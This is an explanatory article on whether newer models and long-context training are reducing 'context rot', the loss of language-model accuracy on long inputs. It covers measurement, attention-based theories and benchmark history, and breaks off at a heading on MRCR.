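# Whether newer models and long-context training are reducing context rot

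## What context rot is and how a reduction would show

Context rot is the decline in a language model's performance as its input grows longer, even though the input still fits within the model's stated limit. It affects chatbots that read long documents, but it matters most for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and keep a growing record of those steps. Between 2022 and 2026, the amount of text that leading models accept at once rose from about 1,500 words to more than the whole of *War and Peace*. Models may not use all that text as well as they use a page or two, and researchers, programmers and model makers disagree about whether this shortfall is disappearing.

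### Tokens, context and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. The context is everything available to the model at one step: instructions, documents, its own earlier output and the results of any tools it has used. The context window, or nominal context, is its maker's stated limit on the number of tokens in one call, which can include the answer. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

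*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of task that make contexts long. Long-input tasks start with a lot of material, such as a stack of legal cases, while long-horizon tasks build up a history through many dependent actions. Agents produce these long histories. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tools and controls what enters the context. The simplest harness, which the paper uses as its baseline, appends every action and result to a single conversation and removes nothing. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, actions and results in one run.

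Suppose an online shop applies a discount code twice, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. (The token counts here are invented.) Instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens and the bug report 500. The agent searches the code for the word "discount", which returns 2,000 tokens of matches, then opens four files at 6,000 tokens each and runs the test suite, which prints 8,000. It edits one file (3,000) and runs the tests again (another 8,000), but they still fail. After these eight actions, the context holds 55,500 tokens. Each further round of opening a file, editing it and testing adds 17,000, so a 200,000-token window fills up during the ninth of these rounds and a million-token window during the fifty-sixth.

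Well before then, the context has become an unreliable record of the code. It holds outdated copies of files, error messages from tests that now pass, and the reasoning behind at least one wrong guess. These are distractors, meaning text that resembles the relevant information but is not the answer.

### Where the term came from

Programmers complained about the problem before they had a name for it. In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused when given more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, and that this was perhaps the biggest problem aider's users had. Simon Willison reproduces the remark in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, a page on his programming blog. On June 18 of that year Willison (2025) quoted a Hacker News comment by Workaccount2, who proposed the term "context rot" for the drop in output quality when a conversation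 fills with distractions and dead ends. The commenter added that even with a good context, the rot became apparent at around 100,000 tokens with Google's Gemini 2.5, and worked around it by having the model summarise the session, then pasting the summary into a new one. Harnesses now offer the same procedure, called compaction, which replaces an agent's accumulated history with a short summary so that it can continue working in a smaller context.

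On July 14, less than four weeks later, Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber of Chroma, which builds retrieval software for AI applications, gave the phrase its research meaning. Their report, *Context Rot* (2025), tested 18 models on tasks designed to get no harder with length, and all of them became less reliable as the input grew. Many people first met the term there. Hamel (2025), in *P6*, a set of course notes on a talk by Hong, credits Hong with coining it, though the Hacker News comment is older.

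Workaccount2 mostly blamed what had built up in the context, whereas Chroma wanted to isolate the effect of length. Chroma started with the needle test, in which a model must retrieve one or more facts (the needles) hidden in a long text, and separated distractors from filler unrelated to the question. The term "context rot" now covers both effects, and one can improve without the other. A model could read a tidy 500-page manual without losing accuracy and still go wrong in a coding session a fifth as long because it keeps returning to its own abandoned ideas.

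### Rot and overflow

Overflow is a different failure that happens when the context window is full, and it is sometimes obvious. In *Gemini API*, a post on a Google developer forum, Fredrik1 describes sending Gemini 2.5 Flash about 1,400 pages of PDF files. At the documented rate of 258 tokens a page, they should have come to about 361,000 tokens, but the service refused the request with an error stating that the input exceeded the maximum of 1,048,576.

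When a conversation overflows the context window, a chat application may drop or condense old messages without telling the user. Android Authority relayed one user's claim that the Gemini app, advertised with a million-token window, keeps only about 16,000 tokens of a conversation active. If the claim is right, instructions that are lost after 25 or 30 messages are not evidence of rot, because the model no longer has them. Window sizes also vary by product and model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists half a million tokens in chat for Claude Fable 5 and a million for its successor, Fable 5.1. Complaints that a chatbot "forgot" something are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what text reached the model, since rot is a failure to use text that the model did receive.

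### How windows grew

Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's NotebookLM, recalled that in the summer of 2022 the team could fit about 1,500 words into the context window. Willison's archive records most of what followed.

| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Model behind early NotebookLM | about 2,000 |
| Late 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | 1,000,000 (limited preview) |
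| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 (claimed) |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,000,000 (beta) |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 |

The Fable figure comes from Anthropic's *Models overview*, which lists the same million-token context window for every model in the company's latest line-up, including the cheapest. The figures for the other two current models come from less direct sources, the software directory TrustList (*GPT-6.2 Astra*) and the blog of the software vendor AI Toolbox. Both match official figures for slightly older models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro (Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*). Context windows vary more among models whose weights anyone can download. Belcak and colleagues list 200,000 tokens for MiniMax M2.7, 256,000 for Kimi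 K2.6 and a million for GLM 5.2.

The largest context window grew about five-hundredfold in under two years. With the exception of Llama 4 Scout, it then hardly grew for almost three years. After February 2024, million-token windows spread to more makers and to cheap models. Any progress on context rot since then has to show in how well models use their windows.

### Three ways to measure the loss

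Write $S(L)$ for a model's score on some task when the input is $L$ tokens long, and $L_0$ for a short reference length, such as 4,000 tokens. Retention is the share of the short-input score that survives at length $L$:

$$R(L) = \frac{S(L)}{S(L_0)}$$

Effective context length is the longest input at which the model still meets a stated standard of performance on a stated task. The standard usually takes one of two forms. It can be a fixed score $\tau$, the same for every model:

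$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \max\{L : S(L) \ge \tau\}$$

Or it can be a share $\rho$ of the model's own short-input score:

$$L_{\text{own}} = \max\{L : S(L) \ge \rho \cdot S(L_0)\} = \max\{L : R(L) \ge \rho\}$$

Since scores do not always fall smoothly, it is safer to require that the model also pass at every shorter length tested.

*RULER* (2024), a suite of 13 artificial long-text tasks, sets the threshold for effective length at a score of 85.6%, which an older model, Llama2-7B, achieved at 4,000 tokens. *Needle Threading* (2024) sets it at 75% and measures length in characters, because different models cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. By that standard, most of the models it covers had an effective length far below their advertised limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that effective length depends on the threshold chosen, and that testing only a few lengths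 can only give a range for where the model crosses it. In its experiment, three sizes of the Qwen3 model had to track a variable through six steps. The smallest model's performance had declined by the time the input reached 16,000 tokens, while the two larger ones stayed correct up to 28,000, the longest input tried. The result for those two is only a tentative lower bound, because with thirty trials at each length, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

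These measures can disagree about whether rot has shrunk. Take two invented models and one test at three lengths.

| Input length | Older model's score | Newer model's score | Older model's retention | Newer model's retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 60 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 54 | 80 | 90% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 45 | 60 | 75% | 63% |

The newer model scores higher in every row, so it is the better choice for a million-token job. But its retention is worse. At a million tokens it keeps less than two thirds of its short-input score, while the older model keeps three quarters. Which model has the longer effective length depends on the bar. With a fixed bar of 75 points, the older model does not qualify at any length and the newer one qualifies up to 128,000 tokens. With a bar of 85% of each model's own short-input score, the older model reaches 128,000 tokens and the newer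 one only 8,000. If that second bar is lowered to 80%, the two models tie.

The newer model improved more on short inputs than on long ones, as one would expect if most progress came from general ability. *RULER* includes a real case of the same tension. One model's scores fell less with length than other models' did, but they were below the 85.6% threshold even at 4,000 tokens.

Retention is the better measure of whether length itself still hurts performance, because it compares a model with itself. But retention figures need the raw scores beside them. Random guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so a model that drops from 50% to 25% is doing no better than chance, yet its retention is still 50%. A model that scores perfectly at every length has a retention of 100%, which may show only that the test was easy. For someone deciding how long to leave an agent unattended,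 the raw score at the length the agent will reach matters more than either ratio.

### Two positions

People who expect context rot to go away attribute it mainly to a lack of training. Long texts are scarcer than short ones, and models may use long inputs badly because they have trained on so few. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) made an early case for this view. It trained small models on sequences of different lengths and tested them every 10 billion tokens. A model trained on 4,000-token sequences reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while one trained on 2,000-token sequences needed about a trillion to reach the same length. The two models' curves matched, at least at first, when the paper plotted effective length against how often training had exposed each model to positions that far apart.

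The makers of the largest models now talk as if much of the shortfall has gone. Google Cloud's *Long context* guide lists the old workarounds, such as summarising earlier text or moving it to a searchable database, and advises developers to start by putting everything into the window instead. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as generally better than earlier models at staying coherent during long tasks. Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running work. No current Claude model has a window of more than one million tokens, so this claim must describe the model together with a harness that clears or condenses its history. The claim could be true even with a good deal of rot inside any single context. All three companies charge by the token, and none of their statements comes with a retention figure.

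On the other side are people who think rot comes with the way models read, or with long tasks as such, and that training only pushes it further out. They can point to tests such as *CL-bench* (2026), which requires models to learn from material supplied in the context. Every model tested did worse as the context grew, whether it reasoned briefly or at length before answering. The best performer on contexts above 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.1, solved 16.2% of the tasks there. Chroma's authors expected real applications to suffer more than their own deliberately simple tasks did. (Chroma sells tools for putting less text into the context, so it has an interest too.)

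The *CL-bench* result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark sorts tasks by context length and the tasks with longer contexts may be harder for other reasons. Extra reasoning helped little on short contexts and considerably more on long ones, so part of the loss was recoverable without changing the model.

People who think context rot is lasting can accept that models will master any given test at any given length. Their position is more defensible if they argue that the loss will return as soon as people give models more demanding tasks. That would still limit how long an agent could work alone, since people tend to give better agents harder jobs.

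### What would tell them apart

If context rot is temporary, retention should rise from one generation of models to the next, both on unchanged tests and on harder ones. Improvement on the old tests alone is weak evidence, because developers can train models on a familiar format and scores on easy tests soon approach the maximum. If context rot is lasting, losses should return whenever the task becomes more demanding. To check this, results on the harder task have to be compared with results on the same task at a short length. A drop only at the long length is context rot, while a proportionally equal drop at both lengths means only that the task is difficult.

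Resets provide another check. Partway through a long job, but well before the context window is full, one copy of an agent can continue with its full history while another continues the same task from a summary or a clean start. The test is the difference in their success rates. If rot is temporary, the second copy's advantage should shrink with each model generation, and eventually the copy with the full history should do better, since it has strictly more information. If rot is lasting, resets should keep raising the success rate. The popularity of resets is a poor measure of rot because a reset can be unavoidable when the window is full, or worthwhile just to reduce cost. Belcak and colleagues found that generating a token at a context size of 256,000 tokens costs 3.6 to 7 times as much as at 16,000, depending on the model. Newer models may also write better summaries, which would keep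 resets useful even as rot declined.

If context rot is a passing problem, training alone should close the gap, without changes to the model's internal design or its harness. The relevant kinds of training are long-context post-training and agentic reinforcement learning. Long-context post-training is further training, after pretraining, on tasks with long inputs. Agentic reinforcement learning has an agent attempt multi-step tasks and rewards it for the outcome, so the agent is rewarded partly for coping with its own accumulated history. If rot is lasting, both kinds of training should shift the point at which losses begin but not eliminate the losses. Closing the gap would then require a change in how models attend to text or a harness that keeps the context short.

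## Theory: why long inputs could degrade a model, and what training could change

Language models process their context through attention, a calculation in which each token draws information from the tokens before it. Most theories of context rot start from some feature of this calculation. By several of these theories, long inputs must degrade any model that uses attention, but the proofs depend on conditions, many of which training or a small design change can alter.

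### From scores to shares

The transformer, the standard design for a language model, represents each token as a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer. Each layer contains multiple attention heads that run in parallel. Within a head, learned matrices turn each token's list into a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the key encodes what kind of information the token holds, the value encodes the information itself, and the query encodes what kind of information would help at that point in the text. To work out how much token $i$ matters to the current token, the head multiplies the current token's query by key $i$, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the score $s_i$.

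The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that sum to one:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The head's output is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. For example, three tokens that score 4, 1 and 1 get shares of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Since the shares sum to one, each token added to the context reduces the shares of the others.

Suppose one token holds the fact that the model needs, and it scores $\Delta$ above each of the $n-1$ others, which all score the same. Its share is

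$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

and setting $a$ to one half gives $\Delta = \ln(n-1)$.

| Tokens in context | Share of the relevant token when it leads by 10 | Lead that keeps its share at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

With a fixed lead of 10, the relevant token's share of the attention falls from most of it to a fiftieth. But the last column grows by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, and a lead of 15 would leave the token with 77% of the attention even at a million tokens. Many papers present dilution as a mechanism for context rot, but it does serious harm only if something stops the scores from spreading that far apart, or if many distractors score almost as high as the relevant token.

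### When scores have a ceiling

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved the main formal result on scores with a ceiling. If every score lies between two fixed limits a distance $\delta$ apart, no token's share can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, so every share falls towards zero as the number of tokens $n$ grows. The paper also showed that a transformer's scores have such limits if its vocabulary is finite, its layers are continuous functions and its softmax temperature stays fixed above zero. (The temperature is a number that divides all the scores, so lowering it makes the shares more unequal.) In any such model, no head can concentrate on any token once the input is long enough.

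That length depends exponentially on $\delta$, and the theorem does not specify it. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores while two of Google's open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give one token at most 7% of its attention, so the typical head was already not picking out single tokens. The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which would allow a share of 72% at a million tokens. In Gemma 7B it was 32.7, which would allow a share of at least half up to about 165 trillion tokens. These are best cases, with one token at the top of the range and all the others at the bottom, and spreads measured on a single file may not be typical. Still, by these estimates the sharpest heads would not reach the theorem's limit until the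 context was at least as long as the largest windows on sale.

In an experiment in the same paper, a single attention head learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. The larger sets are far outside the head's training, whereas context rot occurs inside the context window, at lengths that developers have usually trained on to some extent. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models handle inputs longer than those they trained on than about context rot.

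A simple way around the theorem is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with $\ln n$. A lead of $\Delta$ then becomes $\Delta \ln n$, and the relevant token's share becomes $n^{\Delta}/(n^{\Delta} + n - 1)$, which approaches one as $n$ grows if $\Delta$ is greater than 1. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found that $\log n$ is the critical rate in a simplified model. With too little scaling, all tokens collapse towards the same representation, and with too much, tokens stop exchanging information. Their result helps justify the scaling already used in Alibaba's Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that dilution causes models to miss the right document in very large collections. It tests the same logarithmic factor, as well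 as training on collections of widely varying size so that the model learns to adjust for length.

The training method can also change how a model divides its attention. In one 4,096-token agent conversation, a model trained with standard fine-tuning put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context. Much of the rest went to the first few tokens, where models often put surplus attention. The training method in *FocuSFT* (2026) raised the figure to 41.4%.

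The architecture fixes the softmax formula, but training determines how large a lead the relevant token has. If small leads over neutral text were the main cause of context rot, all three checks from the previous section should support the view that the problem is temporary, though training might need to be combined with a logarithmic factor.

### When distractors score almost as high

Close rivals are a more stubborn problem. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved that if $m$ distractors score within $\Delta$ of the relevant token, its share cannot exceed

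$$\frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}$$

Total length does not appear in this formula. Suppose the agent fixing a discount code reopens the same file in every round, and a line in the current version scores 3 above the same line in each outdated copy. By the ninth round there are eight outdated copies, and the current line can have at most 72% of the attention. By the fifty-sixth round there are 55, and it can have at most 27%. Raising the lead from 3 to 4 would bring that limit back to half, but this may be hard to achieve because the old and new lines are nearly identical, and the model has to tell them apart by their position or by what happened in between.

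Theorists disagree about how fast the lead must grow. Bansal and colleagues require growth in proportion to $\log n$, which protects against the worst case, where every other token is a strong distractor. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, derive a slower rate. They treat the distractors' scores as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. To stay above the highest score likely among $N$ draws, the relevant score must grow roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is 4.3 standard deviations for ten thousand distractors and 5.3 for a million. This is a minimum, because many weaker distractors can still reduce the relevant token's share of attention. $N$ counts effective distractors, which may be far fewer than the tokens in the context.

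Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, reconciled these rates and others, up to $(\log n)^2$. How much a head must sharpen its scores depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) independently attributes the different laws to how the competing scores are arranged. Length therefore has no single rate of harm, because the effect depends on the content of the context as well as its size.

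The simple formula also assumes that only one token is relevant, which is unusual in ordinary text. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measures how many of the most-attended tokens a model must keep to hold its prediction error within 5% of normal. With 2,048 tokens of web text, the number ranged from 57 for a Llama model to 504 for a Gemma model. When the context grew eightfold and the words to predict stayed the same, the number grew by a factor of 4.1 to 6.6. Some of those extra tokens may help, but spreading attention over more tokens leaves less for each.

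Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how competing text affects five small open models. Each context contained, at a random depth, a sentence giving a secret four-digit code for a common noun, and the model had to supply the code. With neutral filler, such as random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time, even in contexts of 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with other sentences about secret codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

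The first of these results is good evidence that padding alone does little harm to a simple lookup. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun. Nothing in the text marked one of them as correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Where no sentence contradicted the right one, accuracy was 97% or higher, but Liu could check this only up to 2,048 tokens, because every longer context contained a contradiction. Liu also measured the share of attention that the right sentence received. Across 126,473 trials, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. In the contexts without contradictions, though, the share of attention explained only 2% to 10%. An agent's outdated files differ from Liu's contradictory codes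 because a careful reader could work out which copy is current.

Bansal and colleagues show why letting a model reason for longer can fail to help when the relevant token gets too little attention. Each reasoning token can carry at most as much information about the needed fact as its own attention to that fact allows, so a thousand tokens that all miss the fact add nothing. In their tests on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, extra reasoning helped on short inputs and hardly at all on long ones. In *CL-bench*, stronger models showed the opposite pattern, with reasoning helping more on long contexts. The theory is consistent with both results, because one reasoning token that does find the fact can copy it to the end of the context, where later tokens can easily use it.

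Bansal and colleagues had more success by briefly training models on the input itself, updating only the matrices that produce queries. For Qwen3-4B, this raised average scores on parts of two long-text benchmarks by 12.6 and 14.1 points. The keys and values stayed the same, so the models had already stored the missing information in a usable form, but their original queries had failed to retrieve it. How far the relevant text outscores distractors in attention therefore depends on training, even when the distractors' scores are close.

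The number of distractors depends on the task and on what the harness leaves in the context, not on training. Better training can keep the relevant text's lead large enough for a given number of distractors, but a longer or messier job adds more of them. This mechanism best supports the view that context rot will last. It implies that losses will return on more demanding tasks and that resets will keep helping, because a reset discards the outdated copies.

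### Rotary position encoding

Nothing in the calculation so far tells a head how far away a token is. Most open models supply that information with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters. The score for two tokens $m$ positions apart is therefore a sum of waves,

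$$S(m) = \sum_{j} c_j \cos(\omega_j m + \varphi_j)$$

where the content of the two tokens sets the heights $c_j$ and offsets $\varphi_j$, and the designers set the rotation speeds $\omega_j$. The speeds cover an enormous range. With the settings of Meta's Llama 3, the fastest pair completes about 5,215 turns over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest completes about a hundredth of one.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reports that Gemma 7B relies mostly on RoPE's slowest rotations, which probably carry information about meaning. The fastest rotations support attention patterns that depend on exact position, such as attending to the previous token. The paper argues that RoPE is unlikely to work mainly by weakening attention to distant tokens, although people often describe it that way.

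This division of labour gets harder to maintain as the context grows. Over long distances, the fast waves act like random noise in the score, while the slow ones barely distinguish a token from its neighbour. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, proving that RoPE attention loses its bias towards nearer positions over much farther ones as length increases. It also stops ranking keys consistently by relevance, so a key that outscores another at one position may score below it at a different position.

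*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, soon followed with a more qualified argument. It drops some of the earlier assumptions about queries and keys and derives a maximum length for a given comparison between two keys. Beyond that length, the comparison either reverses too often as the tokens move or responds too little to a shift of one position. The bound holds only under specified conditions and concerns one comparison in a single head, whereas a full model has many heads that can specialise. Wu and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the fast rotations in selected heads, without retraining, and improved accuracy on almost two thirds of 49 task settings. The largest gain was 20 points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B. They picked the best of several adjustments for each task after seeing the results, so an adjustment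 chosen in advance would probably gain less. But if changing a few multipliers can recover this much accuracy, the models had not reached a hard limit.

Designers can also change the speeds. They calculate them from a constant called the base, and *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that the base must exceed a minimum that depends on the context length they want. If the base is too small, a model can still predict ordinary text well but lose the ability to retrieve facts from far back. RoPE's limits therefore come from the architecture. They favour the lasting view on one check, since training alone may not remove them, but designers can loosen these limits by changing a constant or by giving different heads different encodings.

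### Distances that training rarely covers

A model also has to learn how to handle each distance between tokens, and its training text contains far fewer examples of long distances. A text of $L$ tokens contains $L - i$ pairs of tokens that are $i$ positions apart. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs are neighbours and one pair is 2,047 positions apart. Even if every training text filled the window, a quarter of all pairs would be more than half a window apart, and a sixteenth would be more than three quarters of a window apart. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* reports shares of under 20% and under 5% for SlimPajama, a large collection of training text, with a 2,048-token window.

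At that size, geometry accounts for most of the imbalance. With a million-token window, the shortage of long texts makes the imbalance much worse, because few documents come close to filling the window. Developers can correct for both problems by training on sequences longer than the window they plan to offer. For instance, doubling the training length makes a distance of nine tenths of the original window 5.5 times as common per token of training.

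There is better evidence that this matters than there is for most of the other mechanisms. The two small models in the paper's pretraining experiment had different training lengths, yet each reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training. The paper then tests a method called STRING, which relabels distant tokens with shorter distances that were common in training. In a nine-token text, the distances from the last token back to the others normally run 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. STRING drops the three largest and relabels the row 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. A further adjustment keeps the closest tokens distinct.

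This relabelling raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on *RULER* at 128,000 tokens from 66.6 to 81.7, and Qwen2 72B's from 53.7 to 84.6, without retraining. The effective length of both models rose from 64,000 to 100,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B gained only three points, and its effective length stayed at 32,000. Relabelling also shortens the distances that RoPE has to handle, so these gains fit the RoPE explanation as well. The pretraining experiment is better evidence for undertraining because it directly compares amounts of exposure.

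Models can still do some tasks well at distances that were rare in training. Liu's Qwen model found codes scattered over 32,000 tokens of neutral filler almost without error. Tasks that combine several distant facts probably depend more on training at those distances. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* adds that slowing the rotations to cover a longer window works when long-range connections are stretched versions of the short-range ones in training. Natural language roughly has this property. It may not hold for an agent that must recall an exact file path from 300,000 tokens earlier, because the agent needs the path as precisely as it would at short range.

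The undertraining explanation most clearly supports the view that context rot is temporary, because undertraining comes from the data. Training on long documents and long agent runs should raise retention and make resets less useful, without any change to the architecture.

### Why models neglect the middle

Since 2023, researchers have reported that models often use the beginning and end of a long input better than the middle. But *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the bias also varies with input length and task.

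Part of the explanation is how information travels through a transformer. Under causal masking, each token can attend only to earlier ones. All the others can attend to the first token, so its information can reach the end of the text by many routes, which multiply with every layer. The last token benefits instead from residual connections, which carry its own numbers directly from one layer to the next. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that causal masking and residual connections alone produce the U-shaped pattern, before any training and without any position encoding.

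At that stage, a token in the middle has an influence of order $1/(H-1)!$, where $H$ is the number of layers, or about $10^{-28}$ for a 28-layer network. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, and it still found Liu's codes wherever they were in the input. Training can evidently overcome a very large initial bias, at least when the task is easy, and Chowdhury does not claim that the bias can't be overcome.

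*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the slow rotations in RoPE, a position encoding, create a mild preference for nearby tokens, but causal masking counteracts this over several layers. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine masking, residual connections and position encoding, and often get a U-shaped bias. Earlier theory, which left out residual connections, had predicted that a deep enough network must collapse. In the newer theory, collapse depends on the total mixing across attention layers.

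A competing explanation is that the U-shaped bias is an adaptation to the training tasks. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), models trained to recall information from the whole input favoured the beginning, while models trained to recall recent items favoured the end. Training on both tasks produced the U-shape. Chen, Lv and colleagues, in *HoPE*, also attribute U-shaped attention to components the model learned rather than to built-in decay.

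The two explanations are compatible. The architecture creates the initial bias, and the training data determines how much of it remains. Developers can train a model to attend evenly across its input, so the neglect of the middle should shrink from one generation to the next. Any advantage a reset gains by moving old results from the middle into a summary at the front should shrink too.

### Claims of impossibility

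In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim, that the gap between effective and nominal context is "not architectural accident but mathematical necessity". They support this with separate lemmas on training, position and softmax, but none of these establishes that the gap is necessary in current models.

Their lemma on training shows that a model learns little about a pair of positions it seldom sees. This is the undertraining problem again, which training on more long texts would reduce. The proof also leaves out what the model learns from all other pairs of positions, even though a transformer uses the same query and key matrices everywhere. The lemma on position shows that signals from distant tokens cancel out, but only for an older encoding with evenly spaced frequencies. RoPE's frequencies are not evenly spaced, and its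 slowest waves hardly change over tens of thousands of tokens. Mohsin and colleagues assert, but do not prove, that RoPE weakens distant attention exponentially.

The softmax lemma is correct. If the relevant token's score does not grow with $n$, its share of attention goes to zero, and keeping that share constant requires a lead over the other tokens' scores that grows as $\ln n$. The lemma does not establish whether trained models achieve such a lead, and the paper says only that generic training "may not" provide the pressure to develop it. *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) has the same gap, because it concludes that transformers of fixed capacity must get worse at any task that depends on a few facts by assuming that the share of attention on those facts falls as $1/n$. That assumption fails if the lead grows with length, or if the model scales its scores by $\ln n$.

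Other limits exist, but models are far from reaching them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a ceiling on how much information a single attention layer can read from the context at each step, and estimates it at about 18,425 bits for GPT-4o. Tracking the order of 16 shuffled items, one of the paper's examples, takes about 44 bits. The paper acknowledges that the ceiling does not limit performance on the tasks it studies.

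Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proves that if a model's memory and its work per token both stay constant as the text grows, the number of facts it can recall is bounded, because fixed-size memory can hold only so many bits. This constrains designs such as linear attention, which keep memory fixed to save computation. The limit doesn't apply to standard transformers, whose memory grows with the text because they store a key and a value for every token.

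The same counting argument applies to compaction. As the agent's history grows, so does the number of facts to preserve, and a summary of fixed size cannot hold them all, however well the model writes it. A harness can save the full record elsewhere, but the agent then has to search it for the right details. On jobs where many early details matter later, resets should therefore hurt performance more as the history grows. This gives model makers a lasting reason to improve how models use long contexts, even if resets work well today.

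## Benchmark scores: the same long-input tests given to successive models

Training can in theory reduce context rot, and the most direct way to check whether it has is to give successive models the same test at the same lengths. On two demanding tests, models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the first half of 2026 lost much less of their score near a million tokens than models from a few months earlier. But one Claude model did far worse than its predecessor on one of the tests, and the scores of Google's models at that length hardly changed.

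### Needles and RULER

The best-known version of the plain needle test, from 2023, hides a sentence about San Francisco in essays by the programmer Paul Graham. Scores depend on how the model is prompted as well as on how well it reads. In December 2023 Willison noted that Claude 2.1 had scored 27% on Anthropic's version, then 98% once Anthropic began the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context". The model could evidently already find the sentence, so the 27% would have been poor evidence of context rot.

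By 2024 nearly every long-context model passed the plain test, and researchers at NVIDIA built *RULER* to find out what it was missing. Some of its tasks add more needles, and in the hardest of these the entire filler consists of other needles. Others involve counting words across the whole text, or answering reading-comprehension questions after the testers have added unrelated passages. In the variable-tracking task, lines such as these lie scattered through the filler:

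- X1 = 12345
- Y1 = 54321
- X2 = X1
- Y2 = Y1
- X3 = X2

The model has to list every variable whose value is 12345, which means following the chain from X1 to X2 to X3 and ignoring the other chain.

The NVIDIA team tested 17 models on 500 examples of each task at each of six input lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. All 17 had a stated context window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half met the team's standard at that length. As inputs grew, models gave incomplete answers, copied irrelevant text from the context, or answered from what they had learned in training. Larger models handled long inputs better, but training on longer sequences did not always help.

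Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception. It still met the standard at 128,000 tokens, the longest input in the experiment, so even in the year the suite appeared, its inputs were too short to find the best model's limit. Leading models now commonly have context windows about eight times that long. The plain needle test is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress, and *RULER* as published doesn't include the longer inputs that are in dispute.

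A model with a good needle score can also still do poorly at other kinds of reading. In June 2025 Willison reproduced results from *AbsenceBench*, in which a model sees a text and a copy with parts removed, and must identify what is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.4% on sequences of numbers and 30.9% on code changes. Those code changes had only 10 to 200 updated lines, so the low score is mostly due to the task, not the length.

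### MRCR

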